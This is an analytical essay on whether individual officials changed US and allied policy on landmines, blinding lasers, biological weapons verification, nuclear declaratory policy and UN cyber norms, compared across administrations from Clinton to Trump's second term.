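In 1997 military opposition limited what President Clinton could do about the landmine treaty. He put heavy pressure on the Pentagon to endorse it, according to Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines*. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), he explained that American negotiators in Oslo had asked for time to replace the mines in Korea and an exemption for American antitank systems, but other governments refused. He thanked the Joint Chiefs for changing their position three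 times to make a signature possible. The Chiefs have no vote on the NSC, but a retired general told Time that Clinton "couldn't take on the Chiefs", and the magazine judged that the Senate would have rejected the treaty if they opposed it.

The president may have needed less overruling than this suggests. He pointed out that 37,000 American troops in South Korea faced a North Korean army of one million. Earlier that year, Arms Control Today's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* had reported that his administration was staying out of close involvement in the negotiations and preferred a UN forum in Geneva.

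Clinton then asked David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who favored a ban, to advise him and Cohen on getting rid of the mines. Jones had the president's support, but analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's search for a substitute did not look promising (*Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*). The 2003 deadline passed, and in 2004 Bush abandoned the goal of joining the treaty. His officials presented the new policy as broader than the treaty in one respect, because it also covered persistent antivehicle mines (State Department, *New United States Policy on Landmines*, 2004). Bloomfield announced the change (Gilmore, *U.S. to Stop Using 'Persistent' Landmines After 2010*, 2004), but nothing public shows that he originated it.

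#### Hagel and the 2014 change

Chuck Hagel is the best candidate for an appointee who made a difference. Obama inherited Bush's landmine rule in 2009. That November a State Department spokesman said a review had ended without any change, and a day later, after protests, said the review was still going on. Bush's rule on use stayed in force until September 2014, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against landmines. Robert Gates and Leon Panetta ran the Pentagon for the first four years of Obama's presidency. Hagel took over in February 2013, and the policy changed the following year.

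As a senator, Hagel had been one of the two members of Congress whom Clinton named as partners on landmines in 1997. Obama did not choose him for his history on the issue, so selection explains little here. When the White House announced the new rule, the Pentagon published *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014).

There are two reasons to doubt that Hagel deserves much credit for the new policy. Its first part came out on June 27, the last day of the treaty's review conference in Mozambique, which would have been a natural deadline under any secretary. Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path* described the announcement as the end of a five-year wait, so officials had been working on it long before Hagel arrived. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Martin Dempsey, had told Congress that March that mines were an important tool. Hagel may have removed an obstacle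 by not defending the old rule, but the public record doesn't show whether he did.

The new policy also ordered a study of alternatives to mines, which led to a result the policy's supporters did not want. The Pentagon finished the study in 2018 and, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States* (2020), used it as the basis for Trump's decision to allow mines again. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* credited the Pentagon with concluding that Obama's limits could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. The president and the department wanted the same thing, and either could have started the policy change.

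#### The same text under another secretary

Trump's secretaries Esper and Hegseth look almost interchangeable on landmines. Esper carried out the 2020 change in the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020). Biden reversed it in June 2022, as he had promised as a candidate (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*). On December 2, 2025, Hegseth signed a memorandum restoring Esper's rule (Department of War, 2025). Much of its wording is identical to Esper's, including a line about making the military "more lethal, resilient, agile, and ready", so whoever drafted it evidently started from the 2020 text.

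Hegseth did go further than Esper on stockpiles. Esper had continued to scrap the remaining persistent mines in inactive stocks, while Hegseth limited destruction to mines that were broken or unsafe. He also ordered a 90-day review and listed in advance what he expected it to recommend, including no geographic limits on use. The 90 days ended at the start of March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what the current policy was in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

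American practice on landmines has followed the course of wars more closely than written policy. Trump's 2020 rule allowed American forces to use mines anywhere, but they used none while it was in force. Biden's rule prohibited transfers, yet he approved mines for Ukraine in November 2024. Defense Secretary Austin said the Ukrainians needed ways to slow the Russians down (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). The president and secretary were the same as when the rule was made, but the war was going badly for Ukraine. Biden approved a second batch twelve days after the first.

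The Washington Post's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified American antitank mines in March 2026 photographs from southern Iran. They appeared to be the first mines American forces had used in more than two decades. The images showed no antipersonnel mines, although the dispensers often hold both kinds. If only antitank mines fell, Biden's rule would have allowed their use too, because it covered only antipersonnel mines.

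#### What stayed the same

Some things did not change under any of the five presidents:

- None of them joined the treaty.
- The United States has not produced antipersonnel mines since 1997, Abramson (2026) noted in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, and transferred none from the early 1990s until the shipments to Ukraine.
- American forces are known to have used one antipersonnel mine since the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002.
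- Every rule kept an exception for Korea or had no need of one.

The last point is the most telling, since the mines at the Korean border belong to South Korea, but an American general would command South Korean troops in a war. According to Landmine Monitor, the United States would therefore break the treaty's ban on helping others use mines if it were a member. A defense secretary who wanted to join would first have to renegotiate the alliance with South Korea, and no secretary has tried.

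Presidents have been replacing landmine policy faster. Bush took 37 months from his inauguration to replace the policy he inherited, and Obama took 68. Trump took 36 months in his first term, Biden took 17, and Trump took 10 in his second. Each president could cancel the existing policy without asking Congress, and by 2022 each party had an earlier text to reuse. As a result, the president's party is a very good predictor of the declared rule on landmines, and knowing who the defense secretary is adds little to the prediction.

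### Why the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers

In the 1980s and early 1990s, several armies developed lasers to damage an enemy's optical equipment, and some of these could also destroy eyesight. The US Army's version, the Laser Countermeasure System, was mounted on a rifle. In a 1988 legal memorandum, W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the Army, concluded that such weapons were lawful. He reasoned that blinding an enemy could not be legally worse than killing one, which the law allows.

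Sweden had raised the idea of a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and officers for meetings between 1989 and 1991. The ICRC based its case on medical evidence that a laser can instantly burn the retina from far away and that doctors cannot repair the damage. The United States still opposed a new treaty in early 1995. That May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American programs, and members of Congress wrote to Perry urging him to support a ban.

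On September 1, 1995, Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and support negotiations to ban them. Governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol on October 13, and the Army canceled its rifle-mounted system the same month. The decision counts as at least a program change, because the department gave up a weapon it had been about to buy.

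The protocol's wording explains much of Perry's willingness to accept it. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind the naked eye, but countries may still use lasers to find targets, guide bombs or damage equipment, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. The Pentagon therefore kept nearly everything it valued. It also had reason to fear others getting blinding lasers, since a Chinese company was offering one for sale at arms fairs that year and American forces relied heavily on pilots, whom such a weapon could blind.

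These interests would probably have led another secretary to the same decision, but perhaps not by that autumn. Parks's memo had stood for nearly seven years, and the same military arguments had been available throughout. The new factors in 1995 were a conference with a fixed date and campaigners who had made the programs embarrassing. Perry may also have found it easier than most to judge what the Pentagon would lose, since he had run its research in the late 1970s. No public record shows whether his staff persuaded him or he overruled them.

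Mines make a good comparison because governments also tried to tighten the rules on them at the Vienna conference. Perry was defense secretary during both debates, many of the same campaigners were involved, and the ICRC wanted to ban both weapons. The talks on mines broke down, and governments agreed only on modest limits the following May. American commanders had planned for decades to use mines in Korea, whereas no unit depended on blinding lasers. This fits the idea that individuals and campaigners have the most influence before a weapon has the support of a department.

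The ban has lasted. Clinton sent the protocol to the Senate in January 1997, but the Senate did not consent until 2008. The Bush administration did not try to revive the weapon in the meantime. American troops in Iraq used bright lasers at checkpoints to dazzle drivers temporarily, which the protocol allows.

### What John Bolton added in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention that followed Nixon's 1969 decision does not provide for inspections. From 1995 a group of member states negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a complete text in March 2001. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said no amount of redrafting would fix it.

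Mahley, who had represented the United States in the talks under Clinton, led the new administration's review of the text that spring. The *New York Times* reported in May that the review had found the text unacceptable and listed 38 problems with it. Observers often blame Bolton, but the order of events does not support this, because he became under secretary of state for arms control only that month.

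The departments' doubts were much older. Clinton had publicly supported a protocol, but his departments never agreed on how much inspection to accept. The Commerce Department worried about drug companies' secrets, and the companies lobbied against routine visits. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wanted to protect biodefense research. In September 2001 the *Times* revealed some of that research, including a CIA project to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials had argued that the project was defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

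Another Republican under secretary would therefore almost certainly have rejected Tóth's text. If Al Gore had won, his appointees might have spent another year bargaining over it.

Bolton's influence is easier to see at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, where he accused Iraq, North Korea and other countries by name of having biological weapons programs. On the last day, December 7, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. European allies, who had received almost no warning, were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, members settled for annual meetings that could discuss a few topics but not negotiate a treaty.

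Mahley's review supported refusing the text, but it did not require the United States to stop other countries from negotiating. The United States took that step while Bolton was running the policy, and it matched his long-standing hostility to such treaties. He probably turned the refusal into an end to the negotiations, but this is an inference, since he needed his superiors' approval.

In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, who held Bolton's old post under Obama, told the convention's members that the United States would not seek to revive the protocol negotiations. She promised more openness and cooperation, but she kept the substance of the 2001 position despite coming from the other party and having a much friendlier view of treaties. Members did not create a working group that could take up verification again until 2022, when the United States supported the move. In September 2025 Trump himself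 told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The departments' objections to inspecting laboratories did not depend on Bolton, and his departure did not revive the negotiations. Reassembling a group that had taken six years to produce a text was much harder than dismissing it.

### Leonor Tomero and the "sole purpose" declaration

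Unlike the presidents in the previous cases, who accepted or shared the position their officials defended, Biden had publicly favored a change in nuclear policy and did not get it. He wanted the United States to declare that the sole purpose of its nuclear weapons is to deter or retaliate against a nuclear attack. This would have implied that it would not use them in response to a conventional, chemical or cyber attack. He supported the idea in a January 2017 speech as outgoing vice president, and in a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs* he promised to work toward it with the military and allies.

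In January 2021 Leonor Tomero became the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defense policy, a post that included overseeing staff work on the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review. She had been a lawyer for the Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee and had earlier worked at an arms control organization. She lost her job that September, while the review was under way. The Pentagon said it was reorganizing the office and moving her duties elsewhere. *Politico* reported that she had clashed with officials who wanted to keep existing policy, and Senator Edward Markey asked Biden to explain whether she had lost the post because of her views.

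The administration sent the finished Nuclear Posture Review to Congress in March 2022 and published an unclassified version in October. The Nuclear Posture Review concluded that either a sole purpose declaration or a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would carry an "unacceptable level of risk". It described deterring nuclear attack as the "fundamental role" of the weapons and kept a sole purpose declaration as a goal.

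The earlier reviews are evidence against the view that removing Tomero decided the outcome. Obama's 2010 review, like Biden's, used the phrase "fundamental role" and made sole purpose a goal for later. In 2016 Obama considered promising not to use nuclear weapons first, but his secretaries of state, defense and energy all advised against it. Trump's 2018 review listed "non-nuclear strategic attacks" among the circumstances that might lead to nuclear use and dropped the sole-purpose goal. Biden's officials in effect went back to Obama's wording.

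| Review | Role of nuclear weapons | "Sole purpose" |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, Obama | Deterring nuclear attack is the "fundamental role" | A goal |
| 2018, Trump | Deterring nuclear and non-nuclear attack | No |
| 2022, Biden | Deterring nuclear attack is the "fundamental role" | A goal |

Two Democratic presidents who liked the idea settled on the same formula 12 years apart, with different officials. The common factor was allies that rely on American nuclear protection. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2021 that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were lobbying against a change. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made it even harder to tell these allies that the United States was narrowing its promises.

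Tomero's successor, Richard Johnson, also came from arms control and had worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private group that seeks to reduce nuclear dangers, so any opponents who wanted a hawk in the post did not get one. Her removal probably shows that senior Pentagon officials did not want a contentious review. It may also have discouraged others from arguing her case, but it is weak evidence that she would have won.

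The review changed one program, but only temporarily. Biden canceled a nuclear cruise missile that Trump had ordered for Navy vessels. Several senior officers told Congress they still wanted it, and Congress kept funding the missile and later required the Pentagon to develop it. Biden could not get his declared policy past his allies or the weapons cut past Congress. Opposition from the legislature would have been a much smaller obstacle in a parliamentary system.

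### Whether ministers have more room in parliamentary systems

Canada is the clearest case of a national position changing with a new minister under the same leader. Jean Chrétien was prime minister throughout, and Lloyd Axworthy replaced André Ouellet as his foreign minister in January 1996. That October, Axworthy hosted a conference on mines in Ottawa, where 50 governments took part and 24 observed. At its close, he invited them all back within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. He had told very few people beforehand, and many diplomats in the room were angry. The invitation bypassed the UN talks, where any country could block an agreement. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. Canada ratified it the same day, having already destroyed its 92,551 mines.

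Canada was already moving toward a ban when Axworthy became foreign minister. Ouellet had called for one in late 1995, which surprised the defense department, and in January 1996 Canada had stopped using, producing and exporting mines. Career officials also did much of the planning. In *To Walk Without Fear* (1998), a collection by participants and scholars, the political scientist Brian Tomlin traces how a small group in the foreign ministry worked with campaigners and laid the groundwork for the invitation. This resembles the earlier Canadian case that Hermann cited.

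Axworthy's own contribution was to risk announcing a deadline that other governments might ignore. Belgium had banned mines in 1995, and Austria and Norway were pushing for a treaty, so some kind of ban would probably have emerged without him. It would likely have taken longer, and might have gone through the UN forum that the Clinton administration preferred.

In the same months, Clinton was bargaining with the Joint Chiefs and facing a Senate that could refuse him. Canada's defense department also had doubts, but once Chrétien backed Axworthy, it had no one to appeal to. Parliament passed the necessary law within weeks.

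Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. In 2007 Britain withdrew its oldest types but kept two that the Ministry of Defence considered acceptable, an artillery shell and a helicopter rocket. British diplomats had instructions to protect those two at a conference in Dublin in May 2008. Retired generals wrote to *The Times* urging a ban, and campaigners pressed the government at home. On May 28, two days before the conference adopted its treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

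Brown overruled his defense ministry on cluster munitions, which Clinton had not managed to do with the Pentagon on landmines. But Brown had less to give up, because Britain had no equivalent of the Korean border and its negotiators had secured a clause allowing members to fight alongside countries that still use the weapons. That clause addressed the armed forces' biggest worry about operations with the Americans. Brown was also head of government, so the case is better evidence of what a leader can do in a parliamentary system than of what an ordinary minister can. A defense secretary who wanted the ban against Brown's wishes would have had to persuade him or resign.

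His decision remained British policy after he left office. Parliament passed a law to implement it, and Britain ratified the convention on May 4, 2010, two days before the election that removed Labour from power. When Biden sent American cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak said Britain was bound by the convention and discouraged their use.

British landmine policy depended more on which party was in power than on any individual minister. The Conservatives had wanted to keep some types of mine. Labour promised a ban during the 1997 election campaign, and Robin Cook, its new foreign secretary, announced one in May, three weeks after the election. The career officials and the military problem were the same before and after.

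Parliamentary government makes it easier for ministers to carry out a decision but doesn't determine what they decide. India and Israel, both parliamentary democracies that expect to fight on their own borders, have never joined the Ottawa Treaty. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined only in 2012. After Russia invaded Ukraine, ministers in the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April 2025. By February 2026 all five countries had left. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Ministers from several parties backed withdrawal, so no one appointee can have been essential.

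## Negotiators and the rules for state conduct in cyberspace

No treaty specifically covers what governments' hackers may do to one another. Governments instead have cyber norms, which are mostly non-binding agreements on what states should not do to each other's networks. Diplomats negotiated the main ones in UN groups that began work in 2004. Two of those diplomats, Michele Markoff of the United States and Andrey Krutskikh of Russia, took part for almost twenty years. Parliaments did not have to ratify the results and armies did not have to give up any weapons, so if a negotiator can ever set a country's position, it should be possible in these talks.

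### From the first reports to a permanent body

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 and has wanted binding rules ever since. The United States has answered that existing law already covers cyberspace. In *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, the Russian research group PIR Center treats this as one of the central disputes of the next decades. The General Assembly referred the issue to Groups of Governmental Experts, panels of 15 to 25 people sent by governments. Each panel worked by consensus, so any one member could block a report.

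The panel of 2004–05 ended without a report. In 2010 the next one recommended little more than further talks. The 2013 report was more important, because the United States, Russia and China all accepted that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and networks. In 2015 the experts added eleven voluntary norms. States should:

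- cooperate to make ICTs more secure
- weigh all the relevant information before blaming someone for an incident
- not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts
- help each other against criminal and terrorist use
- respect human rights online
- not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of their legal obligations
- protect their own critical infrastructure
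- answer requests for help from states whose infrastructure is under attack
- keep supply chains secure
- report software vulnerabilities responsibly
- not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams

The norm on infrastructure forbids only damage that already breaks the law, and none of the eleven mentions spying.

The next panel failed in June 2017. Markoff wanted its report to state how the law of armed conflict, the right of self-defense, and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take to make another stop breaking the law) applied. In *Explanation of Position* (2017), she blamed "a few participants" and said they seemed to believe their states could act without limits. Cuba's delegate answered that the legal language she wanted would turn cyberspace into a theater of military operations.

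In 2018 the General Assembly approved two rival bodies, an American-backed expert group and a Russian-backed working group open to every UN member. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. A second open working group then met until July 2025, when it agreed in its final report to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

The Global Mechanism has so far produced a timetable but no new rules. It works by consensus in five-year cycles, with a plenary each year and a review conference at the end. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reported that Russia opened the first session, in March 2026, by disputing how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated. At the July plenary, delegates adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and López confirmed diplomats from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead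 two smaller groups, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. One covers threats to critical infrastructure and the other covers help for countries with weak defenses. Both first meet on December 7–11, 2026. Governments have also excluded 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to attend, since a single objection is enough to exclude one, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains.

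### Markoff and Krutskikh

Both negotiators were career officials who had trained in arms control. Markoff had worked on the first strategic arms reduction talks and at ACDA, and was the State Department's senior cyber expert from 1998 to 2023. The National War College's *Ms. Michele Markoff* lists her as lead American negotiator in all six expert groups. Krutskikh joined the Soviet foreign ministry in 1973 and served in its disarmament department, according to NAMIB's *Andrey Krutskikh appointed Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2020). He later became Vladimir Putin's special representative on information security, and he chaired the first two expert groups.

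Those two groups had the same chair and the same American negotiator, yet the first failed in 2005 and the second succeeded in 2010. Under George W. Bush, the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution every year from 2005 to 2008. Under Barack Obama, it stopped opposing the resolution in 2009 and co-sponsored it in 2010. Obama was trying to improve relations with Moscow generally, and cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 had made the subject more pressing. Either could explain the change in the American position, which happened without a change of negotiator.

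| President | American position at the UN | Who handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, from 2005 | Opposed Russia's resolution; no expert report | Markoff |
| Obama | Backed the resolution; accepted the 2010, 2013 and 2015 reports | Markoff, under Christopher Painter from 2011 |
| Trump, first term | Rejected the 2017 draft; sponsored a rival to Russia's working group | Markoff, with Robert Strayer |
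| Biden | Accepted both 2021 reports; co-sponsored a resolution with Russia | Markoff until 2023 |
| Trump, second term | Accepted the 2025 report and the Global Mechanism, but objected to passages on gender and development | Successors |

The American text changed very little after 2010. *State Dept's Michele Markoff* (ExecutiveGov) reports that early in Trump's first term Markoff said the world did not need "a continual norms machine" and that governments should carry out the norms they had. Nine years later, three years after she retired, the American delegation took the same position. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026), the United States refuses any change that would imply gaps in existing law or create binding obligations.

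Russia's position has been just as steady. In July 2023 Putin replaced Krutskikh with Artur Lyukmanov, who already ran the same foreign ministry department. Two years later, in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), the Russian delegation still called for a universal convention and rejected the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law. Its representatives pressed for binding agreements again at the July 2026 plenary, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Because of Putin's long rule, the Russian case offers little evidence about the effect of a change of leader, but replacing the best-known negotiator made no visible difference.

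Relations between the two governments improved and worsened with events that neither negotiator controlled. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) lists three attempts at cooperation in a decade. Obama and Putin agreed on hotlines and a working group in June 2013, and Obama froze the group after Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. In July 2017 Trump announced a joint cyber unit and dropped it within days when members of Congress objected. Biden and Putin started talks in June 2021 that led to arrests of ransomware criminals in Russia and to a joint UN resolution that October. Washington suspended the talks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

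Markoff and Krutskikh shaped the wording of agreements and the methods used. The 2013 agreement joined the American phrase "threats to" information and communications technologies with the Russian phrase "in the use of" them, because Russia also wanted to discuss what people publish online. The hotlines came from nuclear arms control. Bendor and Hammond would point out that any arms control diplomat might have borrowed the same tools.

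Markoff herself also changed what she would accept. In 2017 she refused a draft for being too weak on the law of armed conflict. The working group's report of March 2021 left that law out altogether, and the experts' report two months later mentioned it with a note that this did not encourage conflict. The most likely reason is the change of setting, since refusing alone in a body open to every UN member would have isolated the United States.

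### What the negotiators' own accounts can show

Interviews and biographies tend to credit their subjects. Markoff's War College biography states that her initiatives led to the 2013 agreement with Russia, while PIR Center's account begins with the two presidents meeting in Northern Ireland and does not mention her. Both can be accurate, because presidents usually announce what officials have already prepared, but the biography cannot show whether the agreement would have been reached without her.

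Several parties also claim a share of the credit for the Global Mechanism. In December 2021, TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Krutskikh calling the open working group a "huge diplomatic achievement" for Russia. In the UN's 2025 compendium, the European Union traced the Global Mechanism to a French proposal of 2020. Russia probably did more to settle who takes part, while the United States and its allies kept binding rules out.

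Some interviewers have worked with the negotiators they interview. In 2021 Markoff discussed the newly finished UN report on a CSIS podcast, *Discussing the UN OEWG with the Mother of Norms*. The hosts were Painter, her former boss, and James Lewis, who had helped draft the expert reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015. People who worked together can explain why a phrase was hard to agree on, which official records do not show, but they are less likely to ask whether somebody else would have got the same result.

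Negotiators' remarks are often most useful when they describe their own limits. In September 2019 Krutskikh told the UN working group that he was following the line "set in my instructions", TASS reported. His tone also changed with the politics. He called the joint resolution of October 2021 a historic moment, but a year later he told a foreign ministry magazine that Washington did not need talks and was "a hopeless case", according to TASS. These remarks do not show who wrote his instructions or whether he argued with them. Finding out would require the cables, which both governments still keep secret.

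### Harold Koh's speech

The best-known American statement on law in cyberspace came from an appointee, Harold Koh, a Yale law professor whom Obama had made the State Department's legal adviser. Koh gave it as a speech at the military's Cyber Command on September 18, 2012. *Harold Koh on International Law in Cyberspace* (2012), the text of the speech, answers ten questions. Koh said a cyberattack could count as a use of force if it did the kind of damage a bomb would, for example by causing a nuclear meltdown or opening a dam above a town. He also said attackers had to distinguish military from civilian targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians. He left some questions open, including how to treat networks that soldiers and civilians share.

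Koh said that the government had already agreed on most of these points internally and submitted them to the UN experts. Schmitt (2012) added in *International Law in Cyberspace* that the speech had gone through full interagency clearance and so represented more than Koh's or the State Department's views. The White House had also declared in 2011 that existing norms applied online. Another legal adviser would very probably have defended the same content.

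Koh's contribution was to get the US position published in a form that other governments could cite, nine months before the 2013 experts agreed that international law applied. This had some value because customary international law develops from what states do and what they say the law requires. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counted only 37 states with published positions.

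A comparison with Abraham Sofaer, who held Koh's job before him, suggests that clearance matters. Sofaer's new reading of the ABM Treaty divided government lawyers, and a later administration dropped it. Koh's cleared position lasted, and the Pentagon repeated it in its 2015 law-of-war manual (US Department of Defense's *Law of War Chapter XVI Cyber Operations*), while conceding that how the law applies was "not well-settled". Later officials filled in the gaps in a way that suited operations. Koh had said only that states must take each other's sovereignty into account. In 2016 his successor Brian Egan said that remote operations on computers abroad do not break international law merely by taking place there, and in 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar view.

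### An office and a post that disappeared

Painter, a former prosecutor of hackers, became the State Department's first coordinator for cyber issues in 2011 and reported to the secretary of state. In 2017 Secretary Rex Tillerson decided to fold the office into the department's economic bureau, and Painter left in July. The UN experts had already broken up without agreement on June 23, so his departure did not cause that failure.

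It did not change the stated American position either. Strayer, who became the department's top cyber official, soon restated the old position. In CyberScoop's *Top State Department cyber official 'optimistic' of U.N. deal with Russia, China*, he pointed to three UN agreements that international law applies in cyberspace. Markoff stayed on and in September 2019 organized a statement in which 27 countries endorsed the norms. The office had little of the protection that the Peace Corps's ideas had, but its ideas survived through a few career officials and several agreed UN reports.

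Cyber diplomacy lost rank and attention in the United States. Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor* (2022) reported that the country had faced scrutiny since 2017 for having no senior cyber diplomacy post, while other governments were appointing ambassadors. Biden's State Department opened a larger bureau in 2022 under Nathaniel Fick, a former technology executive.

John Bolton, who had helped end the biological weapons talks in 2001, became Trump's national security adviser on April 9, 2018. In May he abolished the post of White House cyber coordinator, whose job was to settle disputes among departments over cyber policy. The last coordinator, Rob Joyce, was returning to the National Security Agency (NSA). Congress reversed Bolton's decision in January 2021 with a law that created a national cyber director, whom the Senate must confirm, so a later adviser cannot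 abolish the post alone.

### Persistent engagement and the approval rules

In August 2018 Trump also replaced Obama's rules for approving offensive cyber operations. Obama's October 2012 directive, PPD-20, had required interagency review and presidential approval for operations with significant consequences. Trump's memorandum, NSPM-13, is still classified, but Ney said in 2020 that it lets the president delegate defined authority to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. In September 2018 Bolton told reporters that the government's hands were no longer tied as they had been under Obama. In his 2020 memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, he says he took up a stalled fight among departments and finished it.

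The military already had a doctrine waiting for such freedom, called persistent engagement. Its main theorists were Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at a government-funded defense institute. Their 2017 article in the journal *Orbis* argued that deterrence does not suit cyberspace. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Deterrence is working when the adversary does nothing.
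2. Computer networks keep states in constant contact, and hackers intrude every day.
3. Each intrusion is too small to justify retaliation, so threats of retaliation do not stop them.
4. The small gains add up over time, through stolen designs or manipulated elections.
5. A state should therefore operate continuously in foreign networks to disrupt intrusions before they reach home.

Critics such as Jason Healey of Columbia University replied that adversaries might respond by hacking more, and that it would be hard to tell whether the strategy was calming or provoking them.

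Harknett was scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the NSA in 2016 and 2017. Emily Goldman, a strategist there who later wrote a book with him and Michael Fischerkeller, worked on the command's 2018 vision, which adopted the idea of persistent engagement. Three people without authority to order an operation had thus supplied the language of a new doctrine. As with a cabinet secretary, though, it is hard to separate their influence from the reasons they were chosen. Harknett had co-written *Leaving Deterrence Behind* in 2010, so the command knew his views when it brought him in. Its commanders had also complained for years about slow approvals, and Russia's interference in the 2016 election gave them a strong argument. The scholars probably made the case more coherent and easier to defend in public, but the command would have asked for more freedom anyway.

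The dates also limit how much of the change can be attributed to Bolton. The command published its vision in the spring of 2018, at about the time he arrived. In August, two days before signing the memorandum, Trump signed a defense bill in which Congress treated secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity. Another adviser would likely have loosened the rules too, perhaps some months later. Bolton sped up the change and possibly led to more authority being delegated. Tillerson may have helped unintentionally, because the State Department's weaker cyber office left it less able to oppose looser rules.

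The change lasted under Biden. His officials revised the memorandum in 2022 after a dispute between the State Department and the Pentagon, but reportedly kept most of the delegated authority. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy also kept the phrase "defend forward", its term for stopping attacks at their source.

### Whether practice moved while the norms stood still

A common reading of this history is that declared norms stayed steady while operations changed. That reading fits the United States in 2018. The rules for approving operations changed that summer, and General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command, later told Congress that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. Meanwhile, American diplomats kept defending the 2015 norms.

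Practice had begun to change before 2018. By 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which journalists have traced to the United States and Israel, had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. About a month after Koh's speech, Obama signed PPD-20, which, according to the leaked text, directed agencies to draw up a list of possible foreign targets. Nobody outside government can count the operations before and after 2018, and part of the apparent shift may be that officials began to talk about them. NSPM-13 is most safely described as a program change in Hermann's sense, because it changed who approves operations but not their purpose.

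The norms also permit many cyber operations. Cyber Command broke none of the eleven when it disrupted a Russian troll farm's internet connection on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. American negotiators could promise restraint on power grids without ruling out much that Cyber Command wanted to do. The stability of the norms is therefore weak evidence that diplomats resisted pressure from the military, because the two had little to disagree about.

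The gap between commitments and conduct was much wider for Russia. On December 23, 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the new norms, which Krutskikh had helped negotiate. The same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* still describes persistent state-linked operations as the general pattern. Krutskikh may have influenced what Russia agreed to, but there is no sign that he influenced the people who ran its operations.

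### Since January 2025

Trump's return to office changed the American emphasis before it changed any agreed text. *The Guardian* reported that in a UN speech in February 2025 Liesyl Franz, who had taken over much of Markoff's work, named China and Iran as threats and left out Russia. The news site The Record reported that around the same time Pete Hegseth, then secretary of defense, ordered Cyber Command to stop planning operations against Russia. The Pentagon denied it, and a Republican congressman, Don Bacon, later said the pause had lasted one day. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, head of Cyber Command and the NSA, without a public explanation. Laura Loomer, an activist with no government post, said she had urged him to do it.

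The US position on cyberspace at the UN barely changed. The United States joined the July 2025 consensus but dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they referred to gender and the UN's development goals. In a speech that autumn, it opposed the resolution on military AI but said it was "pleased to join consensus" on the cyber resolution. The same delegation, under the same president and secretary of state, kept the position it had inherited on cyberspace and reversed the one on military AI.

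The difference is probably due to the subjects. The cyber framework was two decades old, non-binding and largely in line with American preferences, and Trump had not publicly objected to it. AI was one of his personal priorities, and the military AI resolution was only a year old. Hostility to international bodies does not explain the contrast by itself, because in January 2026 Trump withdrew the United States from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber defenses, but kept it in the Global Mechanism.

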